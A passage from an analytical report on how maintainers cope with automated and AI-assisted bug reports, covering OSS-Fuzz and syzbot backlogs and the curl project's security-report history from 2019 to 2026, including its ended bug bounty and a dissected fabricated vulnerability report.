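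This is understandable, because without a reliable reproducer a maintainer can't easily find the cause or test a fix. OSS-Fuzz encourages developers to write a speculative fix based on the report. But the fault may lie in the test machine, in which case the fix would change correct code.

OSS-Fuzz also reports inputs that make a program run for too long or use too much memory. Together these accounted for 26% of the reports. Whether an input exceeds these limits can depend on what else the machine is doing, and 30% of the timeouts and 20% of the memory errors were flaky.

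Even when these faults recurred reliably, developers left 21% of them unfixed. Each attempt to reproduce one takes a lot of time or memory, and the usual harm is that the program stalls or stops. GitHub's article says timeouts are often false alarms but recommends looking at them anyway, because a few expose real flaws, such as a loop whose running time grows with the square of the input size.

### How syzbot handles a bug

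syzbot builds several branches of the kernel with extra error checks and boots them in virtual machines. It then runs semi-random sequences of system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the kernel, and records the crashes.

To decide who should get the report, syzbot goes through the call stack, skips general-purpose functions and picks the file most likely to be at fault. It then looks up that file's maintainers. In an experiment Nogikh describes in *Making syzbot reports more developer-friendly*, this method found at least one of the right mailing lists for about 75% of bugs.

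syzbot sends its reports to public mailing lists, so it has no secrecy period and no deadline like the one in OSS-Fuzz. A developer can reply with a proposed patch, and if the bug has a reproducer, syzbot tests the patch and usually answers within an hour, according to Google's documentation.

A bug leaves the open list when its fix has reached every kernel build that syzbot tests or when a developer marks the report as invalid. syzbot also closes a bug automatically if the crash stops occurring and no working reproducer remains.

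A fix can take a long time to reach every build. Syzbot's dashboard had recorded 423,169 crashes from one networking bug over two and a half years. Developers had written two fixes, but the bug was still open, apparently because the fixes had reached only 27 of 29 builds.

### The size of syzbot's backlog

*Empirical Notes on the Interaction Between Continuous Kernel Fuzzing and Development* (Ruohonen and Rindell, 2019) and *SoK: From Finding to Deployment* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) counted syzbot's bugs using its dashboard. *SyzRetrospector* (Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian) gave totals for syzbot's first seven years. The other figures come from talks by syzbot's developers: *Syzbot: 7 years of continuous kernel fuzzing* (Nogikh, 2023), *Syzbot BoF (LPC'24)* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2024), and *Syzbot BoF (2025)* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2025).

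| Date | Reported | Fixed | Open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | – | 1,344 | 708 | Ruohonen and Rindell |
| November 2023 | about 6,000 | over 4,800 | – | Nogikh |
| After seven years | over 6,700 | nearly 5,500 | – | Bursey and colleagues |
| August 2024 | – | – | 1,226 | Nogikh and colleagues |
| December 2025 | over 13,500 | – | – | Nogikh and colleagues |
| 2026 | – | 6,946 | – | Bai and colleagues |

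The reported totals probably don't all include the same kinds of reports. In Bursey and colleagues' figures, about 1,200 bugs had no fix, which is close to the number open in August 2024. Their total therefore seems to exclude reports that syzbot or a developer had closed without a fix, while the 13,500 figure may include them.

If it does, roughly 5,300 reports were neither fixed nor open. Some would be duplicates or invalid, and syzbot would have closed others automatically. In that case, developers fixed 82% of bugs by Bursey and colleagues' count but only about 51% of everything reported.

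The gap between reports and fixes widened in 2024. From January to August, syzbot reported 1,479 bugs, 57% more than in the same months of 2023, while fixes rose by 11% to 530. Part of the increase in reports came from a newly fuzzed file system, bcachefs, which produced 144 findings.

Bai and colleagues' data also included 364 open reports. Their snapshot may not cover the whole list, so this count isn't evidence that the backlog has shrunk since 2024.

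### Which kernel bugs are worth fixing

Theodore Ts'o, who maintains the ext4 file system, has long objected to the work syzbot creates. In the discussion *Reminder: 99 open syzbot bugs in net subsystem*, Ts'o (2019) said that not all of its reports were bugs. He thought it unfair to ask developers to work out which reported bugs they had already fixed, since a program could do that. He also wanted syzbot to lower the priority of crashes that require root (full administrator privileges), because root can already crash a system in many ways.

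Seven years later, in *Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, Ts'o (2026) wrote that "not all bugs are worth fixing". He argued that anyone who disagrees should persuade companies to pay for the repairs instead of leaving maintainers with an "unfunded mandate". Asking maintainers to fix something that neither they nor their employers care about shifts the cost onto the maintainers.

Ts'o does not support the goal of zero bugs. Most of the reports he sees describe bugs that require root privileges or a maliciously corrupted disk image that someone mounts without checking it first. He would welcome patches for the corrupted-image bugs if someone funded them, but neither he nor the people who control his budget worry about such attacks.

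The kernel's threat model also treats a crash from a corrupted disk image as a regular bug. syzbot's developers evidently found some file system reports unhelpful too. In 2023 they looked forward to a kernel setting that would block writes to mounted disks and so eliminate "a big class of undesired filesystem reports". But Ts'o's experience is mostly with file systems, and he acknowledged that he had no time to check whether any of syzbot's other reports deserved high priority.

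It is also hard to tell from a crash report which bugs are harmless. *SyzScope* (2021) presented a tool that looks for more serious consequences behind seemingly minor crashes, and the tool classed 34 open kernel bugs as high-risk. About a quarter of the fixed bugs that Bai and colleagues studied had first appeared as a warning or a hang. For roughly 200 of these, the fix changed code that protects memory. That doesn't prove an attacker could have exploited them, but a team that ignored all warnings and hangs would probably miss some serious bugs.

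Ts'o's root test may be a better filter because it is based on what an attacker needs. But applying it automatically requires a reproducer, which many syzbot reports lack.

Some evidence suggests that money and staff are short. SyzScope's developers reported six of the high-risk bugs and got no response about four. They had learned of "a serious lack of resources" for fixing syzbot's bugs and thought this was the likely reason.

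### Whether minor bugs hide serious ones

Tetsuo Handa, who fixes many of the bugs syzbot finds, disagrees with leaving the minor ones unfixed. Handa (2026) replied to Ts'o that a non-critical bug in one part of the kernel can prevent syzbot from finding critical bugs elsewhere. If a test machine keeps crashing on a bug that is easy to trigger, the fuzzer rarely reaches the code that would run after it.

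OSS-Fuzz labels bugs that hinder further fuzzing "fuzz blockers". The label applied to 11% of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz checked for it. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix fuzz blockers, compared with 4 days for other bugs. For the kernel, shallow bugs and failures to build or boot can stall the wider fuzzing effort, according to a talk abstract from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2025). syzbot's developers told maintainers in 2024 that fixing open bugs helps the fuzzer uncover deeper ones.

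Handa is therefore right that blocking happens, but it is unclear how many serious bugs it hides. In an earlier version of their study, Bursey and colleagues found that 559 kernel bugs had existed for an average of 331 days before syzbot could find them. That average covers every reason a bug might be out of reach, including being in a part of the kernel that syzbot could not yet test.

Sometimes a team can get past a blocker without fixing it. Ding and Le Goues suggest temporarily switching off the failing check in the test build, although the fuzzer then misses other bugs that the check would catch. Handa has similarly asked for a kernel setting for fuzz testing that would make it easier to block operations that disrupt the tests.

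### Bugs and patches that wait for an answer

In June 2019, kernel developer Eric Biggers sorted the open syzbot reports by subsystem (the part of the kernel they concerned) and ranked them with a script. In *Open syzbot reports by kernel subsystem*, Biggers wished syzbot would do this itself, so that people would not have to search through 500 bugs to find their own.

A month later, Biggers reminded the networking developers of their 99 open bugs. The first 18 had all occurred in the previous four days, and Biggers (2019) called them "ready to be worked on and fixed now". He agreed with Ts'o about automation but asked what was holding up these 18, listing bad reproducers, noise, a lack of funding and a shortage of qualified people among the possible causes.

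Later figures from syzbot's developers show that good reports often sat idle. The table covers reports from 2020 to 2023. "Cause found" means syzbot had tested older kernel versions and identified a change that seemed to have introduced the bug.

| Information in the report | Addressed within 45 days |
|---|---|
| No reproducer | 14% |
| Reproducer, cause not found | 19% |
| Reproducer and cause found | 39% |

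Even in the best group, developers had not dealt with 61% of the reports after 45 days. Better information seems to help, but bugs whose cause a program can find may also be easier to fix. *Reducing Time-To-Fix For Fuzzer Bugs* reports a similar result for Google's own software. Developers there fixed bugs 2.23 times faster on average when a tool pointed out the change in which the crash first appeared.

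For bugs that developers eventually fixed, Bai and colleagues found that on average 51% of the time passed before anyone posted a patch, 4% went on visible revisions and 11% on the rest of the review. The remaining 35% came after the fix had gone in, while syzbot waited to confirm it. The long wait for a first patch fits Ts'o's view that too few people have time for this work, but difficult bugs would also cause such a delay.

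Handa complains about maintainers who don't respond to patches, asking, "What are the maintainers for?" Handa works on syzbot's bugs without pay and, by July 2026, ranked second among the developers who fix them. A patch is supposed to have a maintainer's review before it enters linux-next, the test version of the kernel that combines upcoming changes, so it stalls if the maintainer never answers.

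As early as June 2024, Handa wanted a place to test "orphaned patches" that no maintainer would take. In 2026 Handa asked maintainers to say openly when they would not review a fix, so that its author could use another route, where an automated reviewer called Sashiko would check it instead.

Ts'o's argument about shifting work is weaker when a volunteer has already written the patch, but somebody still has to review it. Miguel Ojeda, another kernel developer, pointed out that mistakes in linux-next already take up maintainers' time, and he thought more unexpected patches would make this worse. Fixes can also be wrong. In Bai and colleagues' data, at least 4.1% of fixes repaired an earlier fix.

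These are good reasons to keep human review, but they don't justify leaving the author without a reply. A maintainer can refuse in one sentence, and the author then knows to stop waiting. That would help even if Ts'o is right that most of the bugs don't matter.

How often maintainers ignore patches is hard to measure. Among fixed bugs, Bai and colleagues found a median time of six days to the first human reply. But a bug usually stays open if nobody answers its patch, so these figures would miss most of the cases Handa describes.

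### What syzbot changed

syzbot's developers gradually automated much of what Ts'o and Biggers had asked for. In August 2022, they began retesting every reproducer each 100 days, so that syzbot could also close bugs whose reproducers had stopped working. This had removed more than 60 old bugs when Nogikh described it that year.

By October 2023, syzbot was sorting bugs into 238 subsystems and sending each subsystem's developers a monthly reminder. The reminders replaced Biggers's summaries, which were a spare-time activity and "thus fragile", according to an article quoted in LWN's comments on *Dealing with automated kernel bug reports*. Developers can mark a bug as low priority or remove it from the reminders. For code whose maintainers don't want reports, syzbot's team was preparing to list the bugs on the dashboard without emailing anyone.

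syzbot's reminders for bpf, the subsystem that runs small programs inside the kernel, show how the new labels affect the counts. *Monthly bpf report (Apr 2026)* listed 23 open bugs and 324 fixed ones. *Monthly bpf report (May 2026)* listed 19 open, 327 fixed and one low-priority issue. Three fixes and one move to low priority would explain the whole decrease in open bugs, so a shorter list doesn't always mean that developers have fixed more bugs.

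The changes have had little visible effect on speed. Bai and colleagues found that the median time to fix a bug had stayed at about three weeks since 2019. Among reports whose cause syzbot had found, developers dealt with 39% within 45 days in 2020–2023 and 42% within 50 days in 2025, according to *syzbot ci* (Nogikh, 2025). But the number of reports grew in these years, so repairs might have slowed without the changes.

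### Why the two records look so different

OSS-Fuzz also has a backlog. Ding and Le Goues's data include 5,148 unfixed bugs, more than four times the 1,226 open in syzbot in August 2024. But the OSS-Fuzz bugs were spread over 316 projects, or about 16 each, so few maintainers had a long list. syzbot's bugs would come to about five per subsystem across its 238 subsystems, although a subsystem is not equivalent to a project and some bugs belong to more than one subsystem.

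The difference in speed is still real. OSS-Fuzz projects fixed 71% of all bugs within 90 days, while kernel developers dealt with fewer than half of syzbot's reports within 50 days. Part of the gap in median repair times comes from how each service confirms a fix. OSS-Fuzz can close a bug a day after the fix, but syzbot waits until the fix reaches every build.

One likely reason is that OSS-Fuzz projects asked to join. This took their developers some work, so they probably wanted the reports, while kernel maintainers get syzbot's reports whether they want them or not. But developers may neglect the fuzzing after they join. GStreamer, a multimedia framework, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. The fuzzers covered only about 19% of its code. Some other projects no longer build in OSS-Fuzz, so it isn't testing them. Neglected projects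 like these can have few unfixed reports because the fuzzers find so little.

Finding the right person is also easier in a small project. Of the kernel fixes that Bai and colleagues studied, 10.3% corrected mistakes outside the directory where the crash occurred, and 4.2% corrected mistakes in another subsystem. Fixes outside the crashing directory or subsystem took a median of 55 days, compared with 33 for the rest.

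Differences within the kernel are even larger. The median repair time ranged from 6 days for io_uring, which handles input and output, to 212 days for bpf. Ruohonen and Rindell found a median of 38 days for Linux but less than 20 for three other kernels that syzbot tested. Even when the same fuzzer finds the bugs, repair time therefore seems to depend heavily on the code and the people who receive the reports.

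Missing reproducers are another part of the explanation. Only 13% of OSS-Fuzz reports were flaky, whereas about 60% of the bugs from most of syzbot's test systems had no reproducer in 2024. Kernel bugs often depend on the exact timing of several tasks, which is hard to repeat. But kernel developers dealt within 45 days with only 19% to 39% of the reports that did have a reproducer, so missing reproducers can't be the whole reason.

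Developers are also more likely to fix a bug that is found soon after it appears. OSS-Fuzz detected a fault a median of 5 days after the change that made it appear, compared with 51 days for syzbot. In the 2025 figures, developers fixed 52% of the kernel bugs that syzbot found within a week of their appearance, but only 24% of those that were more than a year old when found. After a week, the person who made the mistake probably still remembers the code.

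Since August 2025, a new part of syzbot has tested some proposed kernel changes before maintainers accept them. It had reported 105 findings by early December. Like the analyzers that Google and Facebook moved into code review, it leaves the work of dealing with a bug to the person who wrote the change and wants it accepted. Ts'o prefers Sashiko to syzbot because Sashiko likewise puts more of the work on contributors and less on him. Testing new changes should slow the growth of the backlog, but somebody still has to fix or close the older bugs.

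## The curl project's security reports, 2019 to 2026

Unlike the crash reports from OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, curl's security reports can come from anyone, so their number and quality depend on the tools people have and what they hope to gain. Between 2019 and 2026, the curl project paid for reports, stopped paying, changed platforms twice, refused all vulnerability reports for a month and then moved most reports into the open.

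| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to December 2023 | 1.7 a week | 15% | 19% |
| January to about October 2024 | 1.5 a week | 15% | 24% |
| January to early July 2025 | 2 a week | 5% | – |
| Summer 2025 | 3–4 a week | under 5% | – |
| 1–16 January 2026 | 9 a week | – | – |
| March and April 2026 | about 7 a week | 15–16% | about 43% |
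| May 2026 | more than 7 a week | – | about 43% |
| July 2026 | none accepted | – | – |
| Late October 2026 | about 10 a day | – | – |
| 15–21 November 2026 | 8 a week | none | – |

Nearly all these figures come from Stenberg's blog posts and weekly emails. The rates up to 2024 and the one for January 2026 are calculated from running totals he gave. A dash means he gave no figure. The 43% is an average for 2026 up to early November. The curl team decides which reports count as confirmed, and it raised its standard in the autumn of 2026, so the last row isn't comparable with the others.

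### Paying for reports, 2019 to 2024

curl began its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. At first the money came from donations, and a typical reward was a few hundred dollars. Later the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that raises money from companies to reward people who find flaws in open-source software, took over the payments. It paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one, according to Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*. curl received a 20% share as well, so the project earned money from its own mistakes.

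By about October 2024, curl's bug bounty had paid 27 people a total of $84,260 for reporting 69 vulnerabilities. Harry Sintonen found 25 of them and earned 35% of the money. The bounty's value to curl therefore depended heavily on a few skilled people.

Of the 477 reports received by then, 65% described neither a vulnerability nor an ordinary bug. Some people had run a scanner on curl's website and reported that it exposed information, although the whole site is in a public code repository. Stenberg still called the bounty a success. The worse a report was, the faster he could dismiss it, usually within a few minutes, so the many rubbish reports took little of the team's time. He worried more about long, well-written reports that turned out to be wrong, because a few of those could stop other work.

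When the bounty ended in January 2026, Stenberg counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. The Stack found 82 resolved reports and $16,300 in payments on curl's HackerOne profile. An older post on daniel.haxx.se says that curl had paid almost $17,000 from its own funds when it joined the Internet Bug Bounty, so the profile probably leaves out what the fund paid afterwards. That may explain the gap in payments, but not the small difference of five reports.

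### Anatomy of a false report

Stenberg received an early example of a well-written false report on the morning of 28 December 2023. The sender claimed that curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections, could write past the end of a buffer. The sender wrote in good English, had a decent reputation on HackerOne and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the fault. He asked the sender where it was, got a series of invented answers and closed the report that afternoon.

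A more elaborate report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, arrived on 4 May 2025. In it, a HackerOne user called evilginx claimed that a malicious server could crash curl and perhaps run its own code on the user's computer. HTTP/3 lets a server send several files at once, each in its own stream. In the supposed attack, the server declares that stream 3 depends on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3, and curl corrupts its memory while trying to follow the cycle.

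HTTP/3 has no such dependencies. Its predecessor, HTTP/2, had them, but the designers of HTTP/3 left them out. Someone who knows the protocol well could have rejected the report at that point, but the rest of it looks like the work of an experienced tester.

It begins with instructions for building the malicious server, which require the reader to download aioquic, a real Python library, and add some code to it. The header of the supplied patch specifies nine new lines, but only five follow, so the command in the instructions should reject the patch as corrupt. A script for the server follows, then another that starts the server and connects curl to it.

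The report then presents a debugger session in which curl crashes inside a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame, which does not exist. To confirm this, a careful maintainer would have to search both curl's own code and that of ngtcp2, a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3, because the function's name begins with the library's name.

The report's evidence of corrupted memory is a processor register said to contain the value 0x4141414141414141. This is eight copies of the code for the letter A, which the server script uses to fill its streams. In a real attack, this would be a convincing sign that the server's data had reached a place it should not. Because the invented details are consistent, a maintainer can't expose the report by looking for contradictions and has to compare it with the real code.

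The remaining parts contain a rule for detecting the attack on a network, advice on making HTTP/3 software safer and a summary that rates the risk as high, but no evidence.

In *Why does the #AISlop problem exist at #hackerone*, Sintonen pointed out that the report looks convincing to non-experts and is vague about how to reproduce the crash. This vagueness protects the sender, because a maintainer who fails to reproduce the crash can't tell whether the claim is false or the test was set up wrongly. Judging by the sender's public history on HackerOne, Sintonen also thought that some projects had paid for such reports.

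### Why declarations, bans and ridicule failed

That same month, in a statement that Willison quoted, Stenberg announced that everyone who reported a flaw would have to say whether they had used AI. Anyone who said yes could expect follow-up questions to test their understanding, and the project would immediately ban anyone who sent slop. He added that curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI.

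Neither measure worked for long, according to a talk by Stenberg that Brockmeier (2026) reported on in *Open source security in spite of AI*. The declaration worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. This is unsurprising, since an honest answer brought only extra questions. A banned user could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report, but a new account has little reputation to lose.

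Stenberg also ridiculed the worst reports in public, which had some effect but did not stop them. In the 16 January 2026 issue of his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, he described a long discussion with someone who said the ridicule had ruined their professional life. Stenberg doubted it, because he knew only the person's alias. But he conceded that such a person might be a teenager who had made one mistake, and that he ought to show some restraint.

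These penalties affect people who expect to deal with the project again, but most of curl's reports come from first-time senders, often under an alias. Punishing one sender does little to deter the next, who may not have heard of the punishment and may sincerely believe that the AI has found something.

The penalties also addressed only a fairly small part of the problem. Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop, while 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. If the team had kept out all the obvious slop, the share of genuine vulnerabilities would have risen only to a little over 6%. Many of the other reports were just as bad but not recognisably machine-written. Stenberg suspected AI in many of those too, but a rule against AI is hard to apply on suspicion alone.

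### The end of the bounty

curl received seven security reports within sixteen hours at the start of the week of 12 January 2026. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, and the team spent a good while dealing with them. By then the project had received twenty reports that year, and Stenberg was already preparing to end the bounty.

The bug bounty ended on 31 January. In the announcement on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg blamed slop, worse reports from people and a change in attitude. He thought too many reporters worked hard to present a finding as a disaster and then did nothing to help fix it. The team hoped that removing the reward would give people less reason to send made-up claims, and that the best researchers would keep reporting real vulnerabilities.

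On the same day, curl stopped taking reports on HackerOne and switched to GitHub's private reporting system. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg wrote on 4 February 2026 that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". In *Daniel's week* of 12 February, he reported that submissions had gone down but that slop had already reached the new inbox. It had also received a report of a genuine vulnerability that had been in curl's code for over two decades.

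By the end of the month, the number of reports had fallen substantially, but the team disliked GitHub's system. It emailed the full text of each secret report to the people concerned, and the project couldn't switch this off. The team also couldn't publish the reports it rejected, label any as slop for its statistics, or discuss one without the reporter seeing the discussion. On 1 March, curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

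### Twice as many reports, and better ones

The quality of the reports improved from March onwards. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, that reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and that 15–16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, slightly above the level before AI. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI in their wording and detail. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that slop had been "practically gone" since the spring.

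According to *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026, the curl project received seven security reports in a typical week. The team confirmed one as a vulnerability. Most of the others described ordinary bugs, and in several recent cases the real problem was unclear documentation. Very few reporters supplied a fix.

Deciding whether a bug was a vulnerability took the team time even when nobody doubted the facts. In *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026, Stenberg reported that on a Friday afternoon he had confirmed the seventh vulnerability for the next release, then changed his mind and called it a bug.

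The work of handling confirmed vulnerabilities grew more than the confirmation rate did, because reports also became more frequent. In the first half of 2025, the team received two reports a week and confirmed 5% of them, which meant about one vulnerability every ten weeks. When it received seven a week and confirmed 15.5%, it had about one vulnerability every week that needed a fix and an advisory.

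The number of reports that identified nothing wrong had probably not fallen either. If 15.5% were vulnerabilities and 43% were ordinary bugs, about 41% were neither, or nearly three a week, compared with about one a week in 2024. The comparison is rough because the two percentages for 2026 cover different months and some of the remaining reports may duplicate valid ones. But the team can receive far better reports on average and still reject a larger number than before.

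Reports had also grown longer. The longest report Stenberg mentioned in *Daniel's week* of 27 December 2025 was 736 lines long. By the autumn of 2026, he wrote, every report was hundreds of lines long and often repetitive. He preferred reports that began with a short paragraph in the sender's own words.

### Stenberg's account of the strain

By May 2026, curl was getting more than one report a day. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that he was working more than ever and spending almost all his days on security reports. He had worked on curl full time since 2019, usually for about 50 hours a week. He wrote that a growing list of possible flaws that the team couldn't control was a mental burden in itself.

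Stenberg's wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He thought he might soon have to cut them, and he was concerned about his teammates too. He wanted companies that use curl to pay for more developers, but he didn't expect them to. He envied projects that had shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them had afterwards received enough money to hire several full-time engineers.

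In 2025 Stenberg had complained about nonsense reports that wore the team down and kept it from useful work. In 2026 the reports were making curl better, but he found the pressure worse than anything the project had experienced. Unlike invented flaws, real ones leave users exposed if maintainers ignore them. Stenberg wrote that the team could have ignored the reports, but its members felt responsible for software they had put into so many devices.

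When people later advised him to "ignore the slop", he also gave a more practical reason. The curl licence gives users no guarantee, but some maintainers sell support for curl, and their customers pay for secure releases.

*The pressure* is one person's account, but other evidence is consistent with it. In October, Stenberg wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. Daniel Gustafsson, who had been on the security team since at least 2024, left it that month, although Stenberg did not link his departure to the workload.

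### July 2026 without vulnerability reports

From 1 July to 3 August, curl accepted no vulnerability reports. The team closed its HackerOne form, announced that it would not process reports by email, and delayed the next release by two weeks to allow time for a possible backlog. It still accepted ordinary bug reports and proposed changes. Stenberg explained in the announcement on daniel.haxx.se that customers with paid support contracts would keep their full service. Anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until August or buy a contract.

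curl had been told that this broke a rule. Organisations that assign their own CVEs must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg judged the risk to be tiny and assumed that the body above curl in the CVE system could assign a number in an emergency. Nobody needed one.

The maintainers noticed the difference within days. According to Stenberg, they all felt relieved and went back to reviewing new features, improving the documentation and working on parts of the code they had neglected. Some travelled. Stenberg received only one vulnerability report, sent to his private address, and ignored it. Open issues and proposed changes piled up somewhat on GitHub, but the team brought them back to the usual number afterwards. He called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

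The pause is good evidence that the reports had been the main source of the strain, since the team kept doing other work on curl and still felt better. It is much weaker evidence that a pause is safe. Stenberg wrote in August that nobody yet knew whether attackers had exploited a flaw during the month-long pause. Any victims might not have noticed the attack or traced it to curl.

He also noted that no company had bought a support contract to cover July, and concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may just as well have been unaware of the pause, or have relied on whoever supplies their copy of curl to keep it secure.

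It's also unclear how much work the pause merely postponed. Stenberg had feared that people would save up their reports for August. The number of vulnerabilities in each release is only partial evidence. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* independently reported the June figure and classed four of the flaws as medium severity and 14 as low.

| Release | Time since the previous release | Vulnerabilities |
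|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 8 weeks | 18 |
| 2 September | 10 weeks, including the pause | 10 |
| 14 October | 6 weeks | 24 |
| 9 December (planned) | 8 weeks | 19 |

Excluding July, the September release covers a little over five weeks and contains about two vulnerabilities per week, slightly fewer than in June. The rate doubles to four a week in the October release. A burst of held reports would explain the increase if the team needed until September to work through them. *Daniel's week* of 13 September 2026 gives some support for this explanation, as Stenberg had just emptied the inbox for the first time in a while and had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities eleven days after the release.

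But new reports kept coming at a high rate after that, and the next wave arrived in the same week. A general increase would look much the same. The curl project publishes its reports, so an outsider could count them by submission date to distinguish between the two explanations.

One month also can't show whether regular pauses would work, because researchers who expect a pause can plan around it or publish their findings without waiting. Stenberg is on the security teams of some other projects that took no break. Reports to those projects did not slow down in July, so the volume had not fallen on its own.

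### Minor flaws in the open

The October release fixed a record number of vulnerabilities for curl. Stenberg also maintains three older versions for users who can't upgrade, and copying the fixes into them took 55 patches, as he wrote in *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026. The team had stopped working on reports for a few days to finish the release without interruption.

The following weekend, Stenberg sat down to catch up, and about ten new reports a day began to arrive. He spent most of the week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them. *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026 gives this workload as the reason curl would, from 26 October, ask people to report low- and medium-severity flaws as public GitHub issues and keep only high and critical ones private.

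Stenberg conceded that publishing a report doesn't reduce the work it needs, but he hoped more people would share the work. His other reason was that whenever curl announced a set of fixes, researchers immediately ran their AI tools over them to look for gaps or similar mistakes nearby. If the fixes were public from the start, those researchers might find the gaps before the release instead of just after it.

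This also lets attackers read about a flaw perhaps several weeks before most users have the fix. Stenberg called that unfortunate but saw no way to avoid it. His argument depends on the team rating severity correctly, because a serious flaw that it wrongly rates as minor will be public while users are still exposed.

Public reporting also gave the team the labels that GitHub's private system lacked, an omission that had frustrated the team in February. When the team decides that a supposed vulnerability is only a bug, the report is already in the public issue tracker, where it belongs.

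In *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026, Stenberg counted more than 50 reports on GitHub since the announcement. It isn't clear whether that count includes the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner. If it does, very few reports had come from anyone else, and the flood of late October had stopped almost as soon as the policy changed. The team received eight reports the next week and confirmed none of them.

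More people also contributed code to curl in 2026 than in any earlier year, with over 200 by 21 November, according to *Daniel's week* of that date. Stenberg thought the public reports gave newcomers more places to start, and volunteers were fixing bugs from the list. The new policy doesn't explain all of the increase, because contributions made with AI had already been rising steeply for about a month before it began. The help also didn't spare Stenberg all of the work, since he now spent more of his time reviewing other people's changes.

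In the first week of December 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent 25 more findings, all low severity. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 5 December that the team had postponed them until after the release planned for 9 December. He also wrote that reports had become harder to count now that most people filed them on GitHub, so outsiders may find curl's record harder to follow from now on.

Stenberg repeatedly underestimated how many vulnerabilities curl would publish in 2026. In April he expected close to 50, in late May the project estimated 55, and by June he expected more than 70. In *Daniel's week* of 18 September, with 45 already published, he wondered whether the total would stay below 80. The October release added 24, and the 19 planned for December would bring the total to 88.

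He counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 up to mid-November, slightly fewer than the emails suggest. Adding the published vulnerabilities to the 18 then awaiting release gives 87, probably because the team had already confirmed at least five of January's published flaws in December 2025. The figures from different posts therefore agree quite well, which makes careless counting unlikely, but an outsider can't tell from them whether the team was right to confirm or reject any particular report.

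### What caused the change

curl stopped paying and left HackerOne on the same day, then returned a month later, while the AI tools that people used were improving all the time. The effects of these changes are hard to separate. There are really two things to explain: why bad reports increased in 2025, and why good ones replaced them in 2026.

Over the four quarters before curl's bounty ended, its reports rose sharply, while those of Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, stayed mostly flat or declined slightly. This comparison, which HackerOne gave Stenberg, doesn't fit well with his suspicion that money was a big part of the reason for curl's increase. If payment were enough to attract a flood of reports, the other projects should have had one too. The spread of AI tools alone doesn't explain the difference either, since anyone could have asked a chatbot to find flaws in Ruby.

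Something about curl must therefore have mattered as well. It is famous and written in C, a language in which a made-up memory error sounds plausible. Judging by their titles, about half of the 21 reports on Stenberg's list of slop in July 2025 alleged such errors. However, Ruby's main implementation and much of Node are also written in C or the related C++, so the language can't be the whole explanation, and Stenberg left the question open.

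Projects that don't pay bounties can also receive a flood of reports. After Stenberg's talk in February, an audience member said that reports to a project that had never paid for them had increased by 600%.

The best evidence that better tools improved the reports comes from before the bounty ended. As of May 2025, Stenberg had never seen a valid security report made with AI. According to *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025, AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, though two of that week's six reports were obvious slop. curl was still offering the same rewards at the time, so the end of payment can't have produced the good reports.

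curl's own use of such tools points to the same conclusion. In May 2026, Stenberg estimated that scans with three AI products had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, most of which fell before the bounty ended.

Either the end of payment or the move to GitHub could explain February's drop in reports. The move seems to have mattered, because reports rebounded in March on HackerOne even though payment had not resumed. Stenberg had suggested in February that some people might not have found the new address. But the tools were still improving, and the number of reports might have doubled even if curl had stayed on GitHub.

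Other projects also got better reports without changing platforms. When Stenberg asked on social media, maintainers from 28 projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, said they were getting more and better reports. The poll was informal, and maintainers with a flood to complain about may have been more likely to answer. Reports to the Linux kernel's private list are firmer evidence. They rose similarly from the start of 2026, when curl was still paying for reports, and most were correct.

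The end of payments is harder to rule out as a reason why slop disappeared. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for flaws in several open-source projects, had paused its payments by early April, so some of the other projects may have lost their rewards at about the same time as curl. Better tools would also reduce slop if people who once passed on invented flaws now passed on real ones, but they would not stop someone willing to send anything for a chance of $10,000.

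On balance, better tools explain the larger number of accurate reports, and neither the end of payment nor the return to HackerOne explains it well. Ending the bounty may have helped to reduce slop, but curl's record can't show by how much. Real findings, however, no longer depended on the reward. The team confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in less than eleven months of 2026, only one of which fell under the bounty, compared with 87 in nearly seven years of paying. (The 81 include some from audits and company scans, which the bounty figure may leave out.) Curl could test how payment affects slop by restoring the reward for a few months, but its maintainers have good reason not to.

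## Restricting who can report, and what a report must contain

curl stopped paying and changed platforms on the same day, so its record can't show how well either measure works alone. Other projects have tried narrower restrictions, each of which changes the sender's calculation. A person has a selfish reason to send a report if:

*chance of acceptance × value of acceptance > cost of sending*

A reporter can gain money, credit or a CVE. If a real vulnerability earns $500 and a chatbot's suggestion has a 1% chance of being one, reporting that suggestion is worth $5 on average to the sender, who may need only a few minutes to copy it out. By Stenberg's estimate, curl's team would spend 150 to 1,200 person-hours on a hundred such reports. On average, only one would describe a vulnerability. A good restriction discourages these reports without deterring people who have found real flaws.

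### Ending payment

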